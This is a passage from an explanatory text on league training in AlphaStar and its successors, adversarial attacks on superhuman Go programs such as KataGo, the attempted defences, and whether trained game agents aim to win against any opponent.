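By the end, a main agent could beat most of the 900 players almost every time, and games against those players taught it little. Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced prioritised fictitious self-play, which draws opponents according to how often the learner beats them. If learner A beats player B with probability x(B), the program draws B with probability

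μ(B) = f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)), summed over all candidate players C

The function f is usually (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that are hardest to beat, more strongly the larger p is. The alternative, x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. The program uses it for main exploiters and struggling main agents. The table shows both functions for a pool of three players, with p = 2.

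| Learner's win rate | (1 − x)² | Share of games | x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 21% |
| **50%** | 0.25 | 23% | 0.25 | 58% |
| **10%** | 0.81 | 76% | 0.09 | 21% |

The published article does not specify a value for p. DI-engine's *starcraft player*, part of an open-source version of the league, uses the squared weighting when it checks for strong past exploiters.

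Weighting by difficulty matters most when few opponents use an effective counter-strategy. Suppose the learner wins 95% of its games against each of 899 players and 10% against one exploiter. If the program chose opponents with equal probability, the exploiter would appear in one game in 900 on average and have little effect on training. With difficulty weighting at p = 2, it appears in about 26% of games. The program keeps updating the win rates, so a player that the learner forgets how to beat becomes a frequent opponent again faster than under OpenAI Five's rule.

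Vinyals and colleagues describe the first weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average. A short calculation shows why. At any moment, training moves the weights in the direction that raises Σ μ(B) · x(B), with μ held fixed. When μ(B) is proportional to (1 − x(B))^p, that is exactly the direction that lowers

Σ (1 − x(B))^(p+1), summed over all players B

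Here 1 − x(B) is the learner's loss rate against B. With p = 0, every opponent is equally likely and the sum is the total loss rate, so the learner optimises its average performance. As p grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum, and the learner optimises its worst-case performance.

In an earlier section, policy A won 90%, 90% and 30% of its games against three opponents, while policy B won 65% against each. Policy A has the better average, but with p = 2 the sum of cubed loss rates is 0.345 for A and 0.129 for B, so this rule favours B. The worst case here covers only players already in the league, so a weakness that no exploiter has found does not affect the sum.

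### One reward, three objectives

All twelve agents receive the same reward from the game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Since they face different opponents, they have different effective objectives. If h is the prioritised distribution over whichever players are eligible, and the bonuses described below are left out, the objectives are

Main agent: 0.35 · u(π, current main agents) + 0.5 · Σ h(σ) · u(π, σ) over all past players + 0.15 · Σ h(σ) · u(π, σ) over forgotten versions and past main exploiters

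Main exploiter: u(π, current main agents), apart from its practice games against their earlier versions

League exploiter: Σ h(σ) · u(π, σ) over all past players

Suppose a surprise attack wins 80% of games against the current main agents but only 30% against each past player, while a solid strategy wins 50% against the main agents and 60% against each past player.

| | Main exploiter's score | League exploiter's score | Main agent's score |
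|---|---|---|---|
| **Surprise attack** | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| **Solid strategy** | 0 | +0.20 | +0.13 |

Training would push a main exploiter towards the attack and both other types towards solid play.

The finished league contains evidence of this difference. Vinyals and colleagues counted three-player cycles in which each player beats the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 that included at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters made up more than two thirds of the league, so about 40 times as many possible trios included an exploiter as contained only main agents. As a share of possible trios, cycles were still more than 300 times as common among those with an exploiter.

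Main agents may still have been prone to cycles. Each one trained against its predecessors, so we would expect it to beat them, and the count excludes any cycle with a win rate below 70%.

### Human play in the objective

The agents do not optimise winning alone. DeepMind first trained a network for each race to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games, all by players in roughly the top 22%. It then refined the networks on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Human data affect the later training in three ways:

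- Every agent starts from one of these imitation networks.
- Throughout training, each agent pays a penalty when its action probabilities differ from the imitation network's.
- In many of its games, a main agent receives a strategy z, taken from a random human game, and earns extra reward for following it.

The strategy z lists the first 20 buildings and units the human constructed, and everything else that appeared during the game. The program measures how far the agent's build order departs from this list by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. Each type of extra reward is active only a quarter of the time, and main agents also play games without z, where they choose their own strategy.

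A main agent's effective objective is therefore

J(π; μ) + c · F(π, z) − λ · D(π, imitation network) + a bonus for unpredictability

where F measures how closely the agent follows z, and D is the average difference from the imitation network. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar does not discount later rewards, so a win counts the same whether it takes five minutes or thirty.

Vinyals and colleagues explain the need for human data with an example. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries flying ones, because it doesn't know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of well-chosen actions needed to build an air force and use it properly, so the agent would stop trying flying units before it learned to win with them.

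DeepMind measured the effect of each component in a smaller experiment with one map and only Protoss players. The Elo ratings below are set so that a program that never acts is rated 0. The game's easiest built-in opponent is rated 418 and its "elite" one 603.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| **None** | 149 |
| **Imitation only, no reinforcement learning** | 936 |
| **Reinforcement learning from the imitation network** | 1,020 |
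| **The same, with the penalty for departing from it** | 1,400 |
| **The same, with sampled strategies z** | 1,540 |

Agents that started from human play and then trained only to win scored just 84 points higher than imitation alone. Adding the penalty raised the score by another 380 points, although it rewards something other than winning. In these runs, an objective that included human play therefore produced more wins than one based on winning alone. The runs lasted 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of a main agent's full training, so they don't show that an agent could never learn the game without human data.

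### What exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues used the same small setup to add the exploiters one type at a time. They rated the resulting main agents and measured each league's relative population performance, which is the equilibrium result between two populations, given here as a percentage.

| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Main agents only** | 1,540 | 6% |
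| **With main exploiters** | 1,693 | 35% |
| **With league exploiters too** | 1,824 | 62% |

Part of the rise in the last column is automatic, because a league that contains exploiters has more strategies available. This would help the league even if training against the exploiters had not improved the main agents. The Elo ratings are better evidence about the main agents. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, so an agent that has trained against league exploiters may be better prepared for this test than for unfamiliar opponents in general.

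Another experiment used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever past version did best against it, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Worst result against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| **All past versions equally** | 1,143 | 69% |
| **Past versions, prioritised** | 1,273 | 70% |
| **Current versions only** | 1,519 | 46% |
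| **Half current, half prioritised past** | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play learned quickly and came within 21 Elo points of the mixture, but at a typical point in training some old version beat it more often than not. Training only against past versions prevented this forgetting but was much slower. The 25-point gap between self-play and the mixture in the worst result is a much stronger reason to keep an opponent pool than the Elo difference, which would hardly justify the trouble by itself.

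### Progress during training

To test the full league on opponents it had not trained against, Vinyals and colleagues prepared 17 agents that each always followed one chosen strategy. The strategies included early flying units and the "cannon rush", in which a Protoss player secretly builds defensive cannons beside the enemy base at the start of the game. The share of the 17 that the main agents beat in more than half of 160 games rose steadily over the 44 days.

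These opponents were new to the league but fairly similar to its members. They were trained with the same methods as the main agents, though without exploiters, and their strategies came from human games, as the league's did.

The league's Nash equilibrium also changed over time, giving most of its weight to recent players, so old strategies were of little use against the newest agents. Main agent 40, for example, joined the equilibrium when it was created on day 20 and had dropped out completely five days later. If training had gone in circles, old players should have returned to the equilibrium. This test covers only strategies that some player in the league had learned.

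Main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. The same trend could also mean that the exploiters were getting worse at finding weaknesses that still existed. A few billion steps from a human-like start may be too few to learn how to beat a very strong player.

### Results against human players

In the first public matches, in December 2018, an earlier version that played only Protoss on one map beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each, although TLO normally plays a different race. According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, a different agent drawn from the league's equilibrium played each game. This is close to what the theory of fictitious play and double oracle recommends, and it prevented the human from learning one agent's habits over five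 games. MaNa later beat a prototype that had trained for only seven days and had to move the game's camera as humans do.

The final version used one network for each race. It had to use the camera, and DeepMind limited how fast it could act. It played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which matched it with opponents by rating.

| Race | Games won | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
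|---|---|---|---|
| **Protoss** | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| **Terran** | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| **Zerg** | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings are in Grandmaster, the highest of the service's seven divisions. The imitation networks had averaged 3,699, above 84% of players. The ratings are somewhat uncertain because AlphaStar played thirty games per race, but it was still far stronger than nearly all human players.

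Vinyals and colleagues say that these conditions do not directly measure how easily a player could exploit AlphaStar in repeated games. Its opponents didn't know who they were facing and had no chance to prepare. In DeepMind's October announcement, MaNa said that as a professional he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

DeepMind released recordings of the games, and other researchers have looked for those weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues reported in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) that Grandmasters had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. The researchers also observed that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it often didn't know what its opponent was doing.

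The cannon rush had been popular among DeepMind's agents early in the 2018 league, before better strategies displaced it, and Vinyals and colleagues gave it as an example of their 17 test strategies. Testing against one agent's version of a strategy evidently doesn't guarantee a defence against a human's version.

### A league on a smaller budget

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent tried to reproduce the league with less hardware. They used 288 graphics processors to train an agent for Zerg against Zerg on one map. They estimate that AlphaStar's full league processed training data about 50 times faster.

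When they copied DeepMind's settings, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, the whole league converged on the same few unit types within five days. At their training speed, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days to train for as many steps as DeepMind allowed between resets. With less time between resets, the exploiters fell further and further behind the main agent, which never stopped training and kept improving.

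Han and colleagues responded with three new kinds of exploiter. "Specific" exploiters start from one of six imitation networks, each refined on human games that feature a particular unit or strategy. "Evolutionary" exploiters continue from whichever earlier exploiter of their kind does best against the main agent, rather than restarting from human play. "Adaptive" exploiters continue from an earlier exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games, so the main agent faces beatable opponents with a wider range of styles. The resulting league used many more types of unit, and the main agent lost only one game against three skilled amateurs.

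For a time, the main agent also built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its base, even before it had seen a flying unit. This made sense against a strong exploiter in the league that walled itself in and then attacked with flyers, but it wasted resources against opponents who walled in for other reasons. Prioritised sampling makes this kind of overfitting more likely because one strong exploiter can take up a large share of the games.

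Han and colleagues also found that the terms of the objective conflicted. Their main agent's build orders drifted away from human ones despite the reward for following them. Keeping that reward active in every game, instead of a quarter of them, stopped the drift but made the agent improve much more slowly.

### Giving exploiters a direction

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, rebuilt AlphaStar's method for Protoss and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. This supports the less favourable reading of the trend that Vinyals and colleagues reported. But the rebuilt version ran on much less hardware than the original, and Han and colleagues had already shown that limited hardware alone weakens exploiters.

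Their own program, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a particular strategy to learn or practise. Some start from the main agent's current weights and practise one of the strategies with which it wins most often, to find errors in how the main agent controls its units. Others start from the imitation network and learn a strategy that the main agent carries out badly or rarely tries. ROA-Star also has a component that predicts what the opponent is building out of sight, and agents earn a reward when scouting improves the prediction. In a test against an opponent that always played one particular Stalker attack, adding this component raised the win rate from 22% to 52%.

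After ten days of training on equal hardware, Huang and colleagues tested both main agents against every player from both leagues.

| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| **Average win rate** | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| **Win rate against its worst opponent** | 1% | 44% |

The average win rates differ by 14 percentage points and the worst-case win rates by 43. One opponent beat the rebuilt AlphaStar in 99% of games, a weakness that its good average doesn't show. The comparison somewhat favours ROA-Star, because the test included ROA-Star's own exploiters, which its main agent had trained against and the rebuilt AlphaStar had not.

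Huang and colleagues then ran a test that DeepMind had not. After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, in two sessions a week apart. The professionals knew they were playing a program, could study recordings between games, and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. Two of them chose to be paid more for wins than for losses. ROA-Star finished 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10 against the three.

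The paper concludes that the professionals found no strategy that consistently beat ROA-Star. However, it reports that the program led all three players at first and that its win rate fell as they learned more about it. If the program led early and finished 10–10 against those two players, it must have lost more than half of its remaining games against them. Twenty games are too few to tell whether its win rate would have levelled off or kept falling.

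### Later leagues

Many recent projects use the word "league" more loosely, or borrow only part of DeepMind's method. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a simple fighting game, plays 80% of games against the agent's current version. It uses prioritised sampling with p = ½, but draws only on that agent's own checkpoints. With this exponent, the three opponents in the earlier example would appear in 16%, 36% and 48% of prioritised games, a much milder preference for hard opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits training evenly between the latest opponent and past opponents chosen by prioritised sampling. Neither setup has exploiters, which raised the main agent's Elo by 284 points in AlphaStar's ablations.

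A fixed set of varied opponents provides diversity with less compute. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner races against its own past versions three quarters of the time and otherwise against one of 20 frozen policies. Four of these ignore other racers and minimise their lap time, which makes them aggressive in ways that copies of the learner are not. The other 16 come from four agents that learned to coordinate with one another while training together, but failed to coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

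Training against opponents that keep learning may still be worthwhile. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies six agents that share a resource and must deter any member from taking too much. Agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters had an exploitability of 1.20 to 1.51, on a scale where an unprotected group scores 6. Those trained against one fixed adversary scored 1.90 to 2.24. These figures can't be compared with those for StarCraft II because this is not a two-player zero-sum game. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) presents a method intended to train exploiters on less data.

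League training can leave agents with large weaknesses even when the league includes learned exploiters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several training methods on the fighting game Street Fighter, then freezes each agent and trains a new opponent to beat it. League training and PSRO made agents more robust than ordinary training did, but the opponent trained against the league agent still beat it about 94% of the time.

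## Attacks on superhuman Go programs and attempts to repair them

In several of the tests described earlier, researchers froze an agent (the victim) and trained a new one (the adversary) to beat it. This training favours whatever beats the victim, even if it is useless against other opponents.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained adversaries to beat simulated humanoid robots, including the wrestlers and ball-kickers that OpenAI had trained by self-play. The adversaries won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. Victims that couldn't see the adversary's position did better against it, though they did worse against normal opponents. This suggests that the adversary won largely by influencing what the victim saw rather than by playing the game well.

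These robots performed below human level, and a robot can fall over after a small error, so a much stronger agent in a game of discrete moves might not have had the same problem. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by an improved version of AlphaZero's method.

They estimate that the KataGo network they attacked is superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move, and more than 600 Elo points above the best human player at 512 visits. The estimate links the ratings of several programs, so it assumes no cycles among those programs. It starts from ELF OpenGo, an older program that won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

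### Training an adversary against KataGo

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could give KataGo's network any position and see the output. Its own network started from random weights and had six blocks of layers, compared with forty in KataGo's.

In self-play, a program learns from the moves of both sides. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary only on its own moves, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. They also changed the tree search, because AlphaZero's search tends to reject traps that the program itself would avoid. Like the method of Timbers and colleagues, the modified search draws KataGo's moves from KataGo's network, which lets the adversary plan for mistakes that KataGo is likely to make.

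This prediction leaves out KataGo's own search. A more accurate version runs that search at every KataGo turn in the tree, but if KataGo uses 4,096 visits, the adversary needs roughly 4,096 times as much compute. Wang and colleagues mostly used the version without KataGo's search.

An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, so it first played an early, weak checkpoint of KataGo. When the adversary won more than half its games, the training program switched to a stronger checkpoint. Once the adversary could beat the latest network playing without search, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits and raised the required win rate to 75%.

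### The passing trick

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are "dead", meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting the score. The computer rules in this experiment leave dead stones on the board. A player scores for its own stones and for empty areas that border only its own stones.

The first adversary took one corner and left some stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, although it could still have captured those stones. The adversary also passed and won, because its stones stopped KataGo's territory from counting. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

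KataGo was probably not just following human custom. Wang and colleagues had turned off its options for human-style play, and the rules they used were at least as common in its training as any other version.

A little search made the trick much less effective. With 8 visits, KataGo lost 15% of games to the adversary's less compute-intensive search, though it lost 88% to the more accurate one. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

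The patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so both players should leave it alone. KataGo would normally pass in these positions, but the patch forced it to move. In a separate training run, another adversary learned to set them up. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

### The cyclic attack

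Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo and found a far more serious weakness. Stones of one colour connected along the board's lines form a group. The opponent captures a group by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the attack unfolds. The adversary first forms a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, the "cyclic" group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring. This capture usually decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its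 chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **No search, patched** | 1,048 | 100% |
| **4,096, patched** | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| **4,096, original** | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| **1 million, original** | 50 | 82% |
| **10 million, original** | 50 | 72% |

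At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo's average reward was 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946. Its exploitability was therefore at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1, although it was far stronger than any human. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of its games. That figure is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way because it comes from only 50 games.

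Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary played less than 2% as many games, but the later ones took a lot of compute because KataGo searched so much in them. An earlier checkpoint, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before a targeted search found both.

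### A cycle with a superhuman program in it

The adversary plays Go badly. Human amateurs beat it, and so did novices on a public Go server where the researchers ran it for a month. The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

As with other cycles, Elo ratings cannot describe these results. The 97.3% win rate would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, but the adversary loses to amateurs.

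The cycle shows that the adversary isn't simply a better player trained with less compute, a possibility that Rerun's wins over OpenAI Five left open. If the adversary were generally stronger than KataGo, it would beat amateurs easily.

Under the spinning-top hypothesis, Go becomes more transitive as players get stronger, so Wang and colleagues had reason to expect few cycles at this level. Their result shows that a program can be far stronger than the best humans and still lose to a strategy that novices beat. It does not refute the hypothesis, because KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its record against humans suggests.

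### A human can carry out the attack

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with a nine-stone advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

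Pelrine is a strong amateur, and the attack takes skill. The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares Pelrine's level to an international master's in chess. Its recipe for the attack starts with a small group that has just enough space to live inside the program's territory. The player lets the program surround this group, then loosely encircles the program's surrounding stones and starts to fill their liberties, even if a count suggests that it's too late to win the race. The program usually plays elsewhere.

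Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. These win rates are low, but the adversary loses to novices, so it should win almost no games against superhuman programs. It was also at a disadvantage because its search used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Other people have since used cyclic attacks by hand against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

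### More opponents in training

KataGo had practised against itself, so one remedy is to train against a wider range of opponents. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested this in two simulated environments far simpler than Go. They trained agents against opponent pools of different sizes, then froze each agent and trained a new adversary to beat it. Adversaries took longer to find weaknesses in agents trained against larger pools, but the larger pools did not remove those weaknesses.

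### Practice from dangerous positions

KataGo's developers changed the starting positions of training games instead of the opponents, which takes less compute. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began in positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more such positions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the repaired program in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* It never lost to the original adversary, but training the adversary further against it raised the adversary's win rate to 92%. This training took 8% as much computation as the defence. The adversary still won by capturing a ring, using a slightly different version of its old strategy.

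The adversary's success depended on how much KataGo searched. The table shows how adversaries did against successive KataGo networks after training against each one. The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary that the researchers started from. (It gives 10% for the original attack, not 14%, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

| KataGo network | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost as a share of KataGo's |
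|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2022, before the defence** | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| **May 2023** | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| **December 2023** | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| **December 2023** | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| **May 2024** | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| **May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The May 2024 network had trained on cyclic positions the longest, yet it lost more often than its 2023 predecessors. It may not have been more vulnerable, because each network faced a different adversary. The May network's adversary had a different training schedule and used less total compute than the one that attacked the December 2023 network. A better attack might have beaten the December network more often, so its 27% loss rate is only a lower bound.

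### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses unrelated to rings. They took an early checkpoint of the original adversary, from before it learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason.

When the adversary captures the two stones, KataGo would normally capture one stone in return. But most versions of Go forbid any move that repeats an earlier whole-board position, and the adversary arranges the board so that KataGo's recapture would do this. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead then comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo. This happens even though KataGo's network has an input that marks moves the rule forbids. A human could avoid the problem by not offering the two stones.

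The gift attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, and training it took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. It became less effective with more search, as expected for a mistake whose consequences appear within a few moves. It still shows that a year of practice against cyclic positions had not fixed a different weakness.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In their second defence, Tseng and colleagues made the attacker part of the training. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, then trained the two in turn for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, so its effective objective in each round was

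0.82 · u(π, current self) + 0.18 · u(π, latest adversary)

When KataGo stopped improving against that adversary, the researchers froze KataGo and trained the adversary against the new version. This resembles AlphaStar's league with a single main exploiter, except that the two sides took turns training.

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. Then the adversary trained again and usually found another way to win. The final KataGo lost 59% of games to the last adversary at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary took 26% as much compute as training its victim.

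Tseng and colleagues also attacked the final KataGo with two adversaries that had not taken part in the long contest, since one that had might be unusually well adapted to its opponent. At 512 visits, the two new adversaries won 81% and 91% of games, after training with 5% and 9% of the compute used to train the victim. Both had learned new versions of the cyclic attack. Both won less often with more search, and the first won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

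The defence also seems to have made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the version that had been through all nine rounds.

This defence was limited partly because finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Nine rounds therefore gave KataGo only a small sample of the possible attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might become fully robust if researchers could find a much larger variety of attacks with less computation.

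### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs with this weakness use, or probably use, convolutional networks. In each layer, a point on the board receives information only from nearby points. In a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, every point can receive information directly from every other point, which might make a large ring easier to recognise.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go by self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11.

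The extra training for this attack took about 410 days on one graphics processor, or 73% of the time needed to train the transformer. The experiment shows that changing the type of network is not enough by itself to prevent such attacks. It doesn't rule out that a larger transformer with more training would do better, since this one had received only a small fraction of KataGo's training.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

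David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network has to pass information across the board step by step. Wu thinks the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and the total arriving from its eastern neighbour is three, the network passes a total of four to its western neighbour.

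This works when a group branches like a tree, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. In a ring, the totals can keep going round, so the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as safe when the opponent is about to capture it.

Wu tested part of this explanation by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When a change broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the error disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on a position with a ring and on one that differed by a single stone. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few components differed strongly in layer 26. Later training on cyclic positions changed the same components.

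Wu estimates that large rings that affect the result occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a network gains little by learning a more complicated way to count. Wu is more than 70% confident in the general explanation that the network's structure favours the simple method and that this method rarely causes losses in training games.

Self-play can also hide the error. If the network rates a threatened ring as safe, neither player is likely to attack or defend it, so the ring often survives and the result seems to confirm the wrong evaluation.

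However, a network can learn the same error without self-play. Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). Its evaluations of circular patterns had a mean squared error of 2.58. If evaluations run from −1 to +1, as in AlphaZero, a network that called every position even would have an error of 1. Circular patterns are rare in human games too, so the shortage of examples seems to matter more than whether they come from self-play.

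Ju and colleagues reduced the error to 1.07 by mixing transformer layers with convolutional ones. In 24 recorded games by the cyclic adversary, the mixed network also cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%, so the network's structure does make a difference. But the adversary was targeting KataGo in those games, and KataGo's own repair had also worked against old attacks but failed against a newly trained one.

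The weakness probably survived after KataGo began to practise against rings because the rings vary. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it. Tseng and colleagues found that the successful attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A human can apply the same idea to every ring, but the networks' training on some rings did not carry over well to others.

Limited search also contributes to the vulnerability. More visits always made the attack harder, but if the capture is many moves away, the search stops at positions where the ring is still on the board, and the network rates the ring as safe there too. By the time the search reaches the capture, it is often too late to prevent it. Search therefore defends against the gift attack more easily than the cyclic one.

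### How much the defences achieved

One could read the results more favourably. The researchers' own summary, *Beyond the Board*, notes that new attacks needed more training than the attack on the undefended program. The original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits after about 2,200 days of training on one graphics processor. The adversary from the last of the nine rounds trained for about 7,300 days and won only 59%. Wang and colleagues also consider it plausible that, with much more practice of this kind, KataGo would take too much computation to exploit.

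If the aim is to make attacks take more computation to find, the defences partly succeeded. They also protect a program better at 65,536 visits per move than at 512. But once an attacker finds a weakness, anyone can copy the attack without repeating the training, as Pelrine did. He also carried out several of the newer attacks against the defended programs.

Tseng and colleagues propose a different standard, which they call human robustness. A program meets it if there is no point in a game where an ordinary skilled human could take over and reliably do much better. None of the programs they tested met it. An amateur can defeat the cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. A program that keeps making a mistake an amateur would avoid fails this standard, even if attacking it takes more effort.

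### KataGo in 2026

The most recent network in these tests dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed a lot since. In April 2026, KataGo's training site announced a new, very strong large network and began to use it for self-play. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that KataGo had also released transformer networks by August 2026, and that they are significantly stronger and misread complicated fights less often.

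KataGo's developers continued training networks to fix known blind spots through 2025, according to *Extra Networks*, the project's page of specialised versions. The page also says that Go networks in general are weaker in positions with very large groups or capturing races, the kind of position that a cyclic attack creates.

These notes contain no results against newly trained adversaries, and the win rates from 2024 may not hold for the new networks. KataGo's ratings come from games between its own networks, with a variety of opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. The ratings therefore won't reflect a weakness that all the networks share if none of them exploits it.

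A July 2026 match against a human gives some idea of KataGo's strength in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, spent months studying KataGo and then beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. Many experts had thought that even one win would be a success, and Shin was not confident that he could repeat the result. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten an earlier KataGo after giving it nine stones.

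## Whether such agents aim to win against anyone

The effective objective is what training rewards. Knowing it isn't enough to tell what the trained agent steers towards, or whether it steers towards anything. KataGo is strong against people but has lost to the cyclic attack, and these results are compatible with several answers.

Such an agent may aim to win against any opponent (the universal aim) or only against opponents like those it met in training (the familiar aim). Or it may have no aim worth naming and may simply have learned a huge number of responses to positions (learned responses).

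### The case for each description

Assuming that an agent aims to win against anyone helps us predict its behaviour. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to explain why. We could predict its next move by working through its program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Someone taking this stance towards AlphaZero would have expected it to beat Stockfish, even though it had never trained against Stockfish.

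An agent's moves can also show which aim fits it best. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* mentions the slightly slack moves that AlphaGo made when it was far ahead. A player trying to maximize its margin of victory would avoid such moves, but a player that cared only about winning would have no reason to.

The aim of beating familiar opponents explains an agent's defeats as well as its victories. In AlphaStar's league, the main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, so anyone who assumed they were trying to beat every opponent would have predicted their play badly.

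A chess endgame table is the best comparison for learned responses. Computers have worked out the result under perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, so a program can look up a winning move whenever one exists and win against any opponent. The program doesn't compare outcomes as it plays, because that was done when the table was built. A trained network might be a compressed and imperfect table of this kind. *Physics of RL*, an essay on what reinforcement learning selects for, describes the limiting case as a model that memorises good actions for every training environment without representing reward.

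Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains how such a network could arise. If recognising a shape on the board and responding to it leads to wins, training strengthens that response, whether or not anything in the network represents winning.

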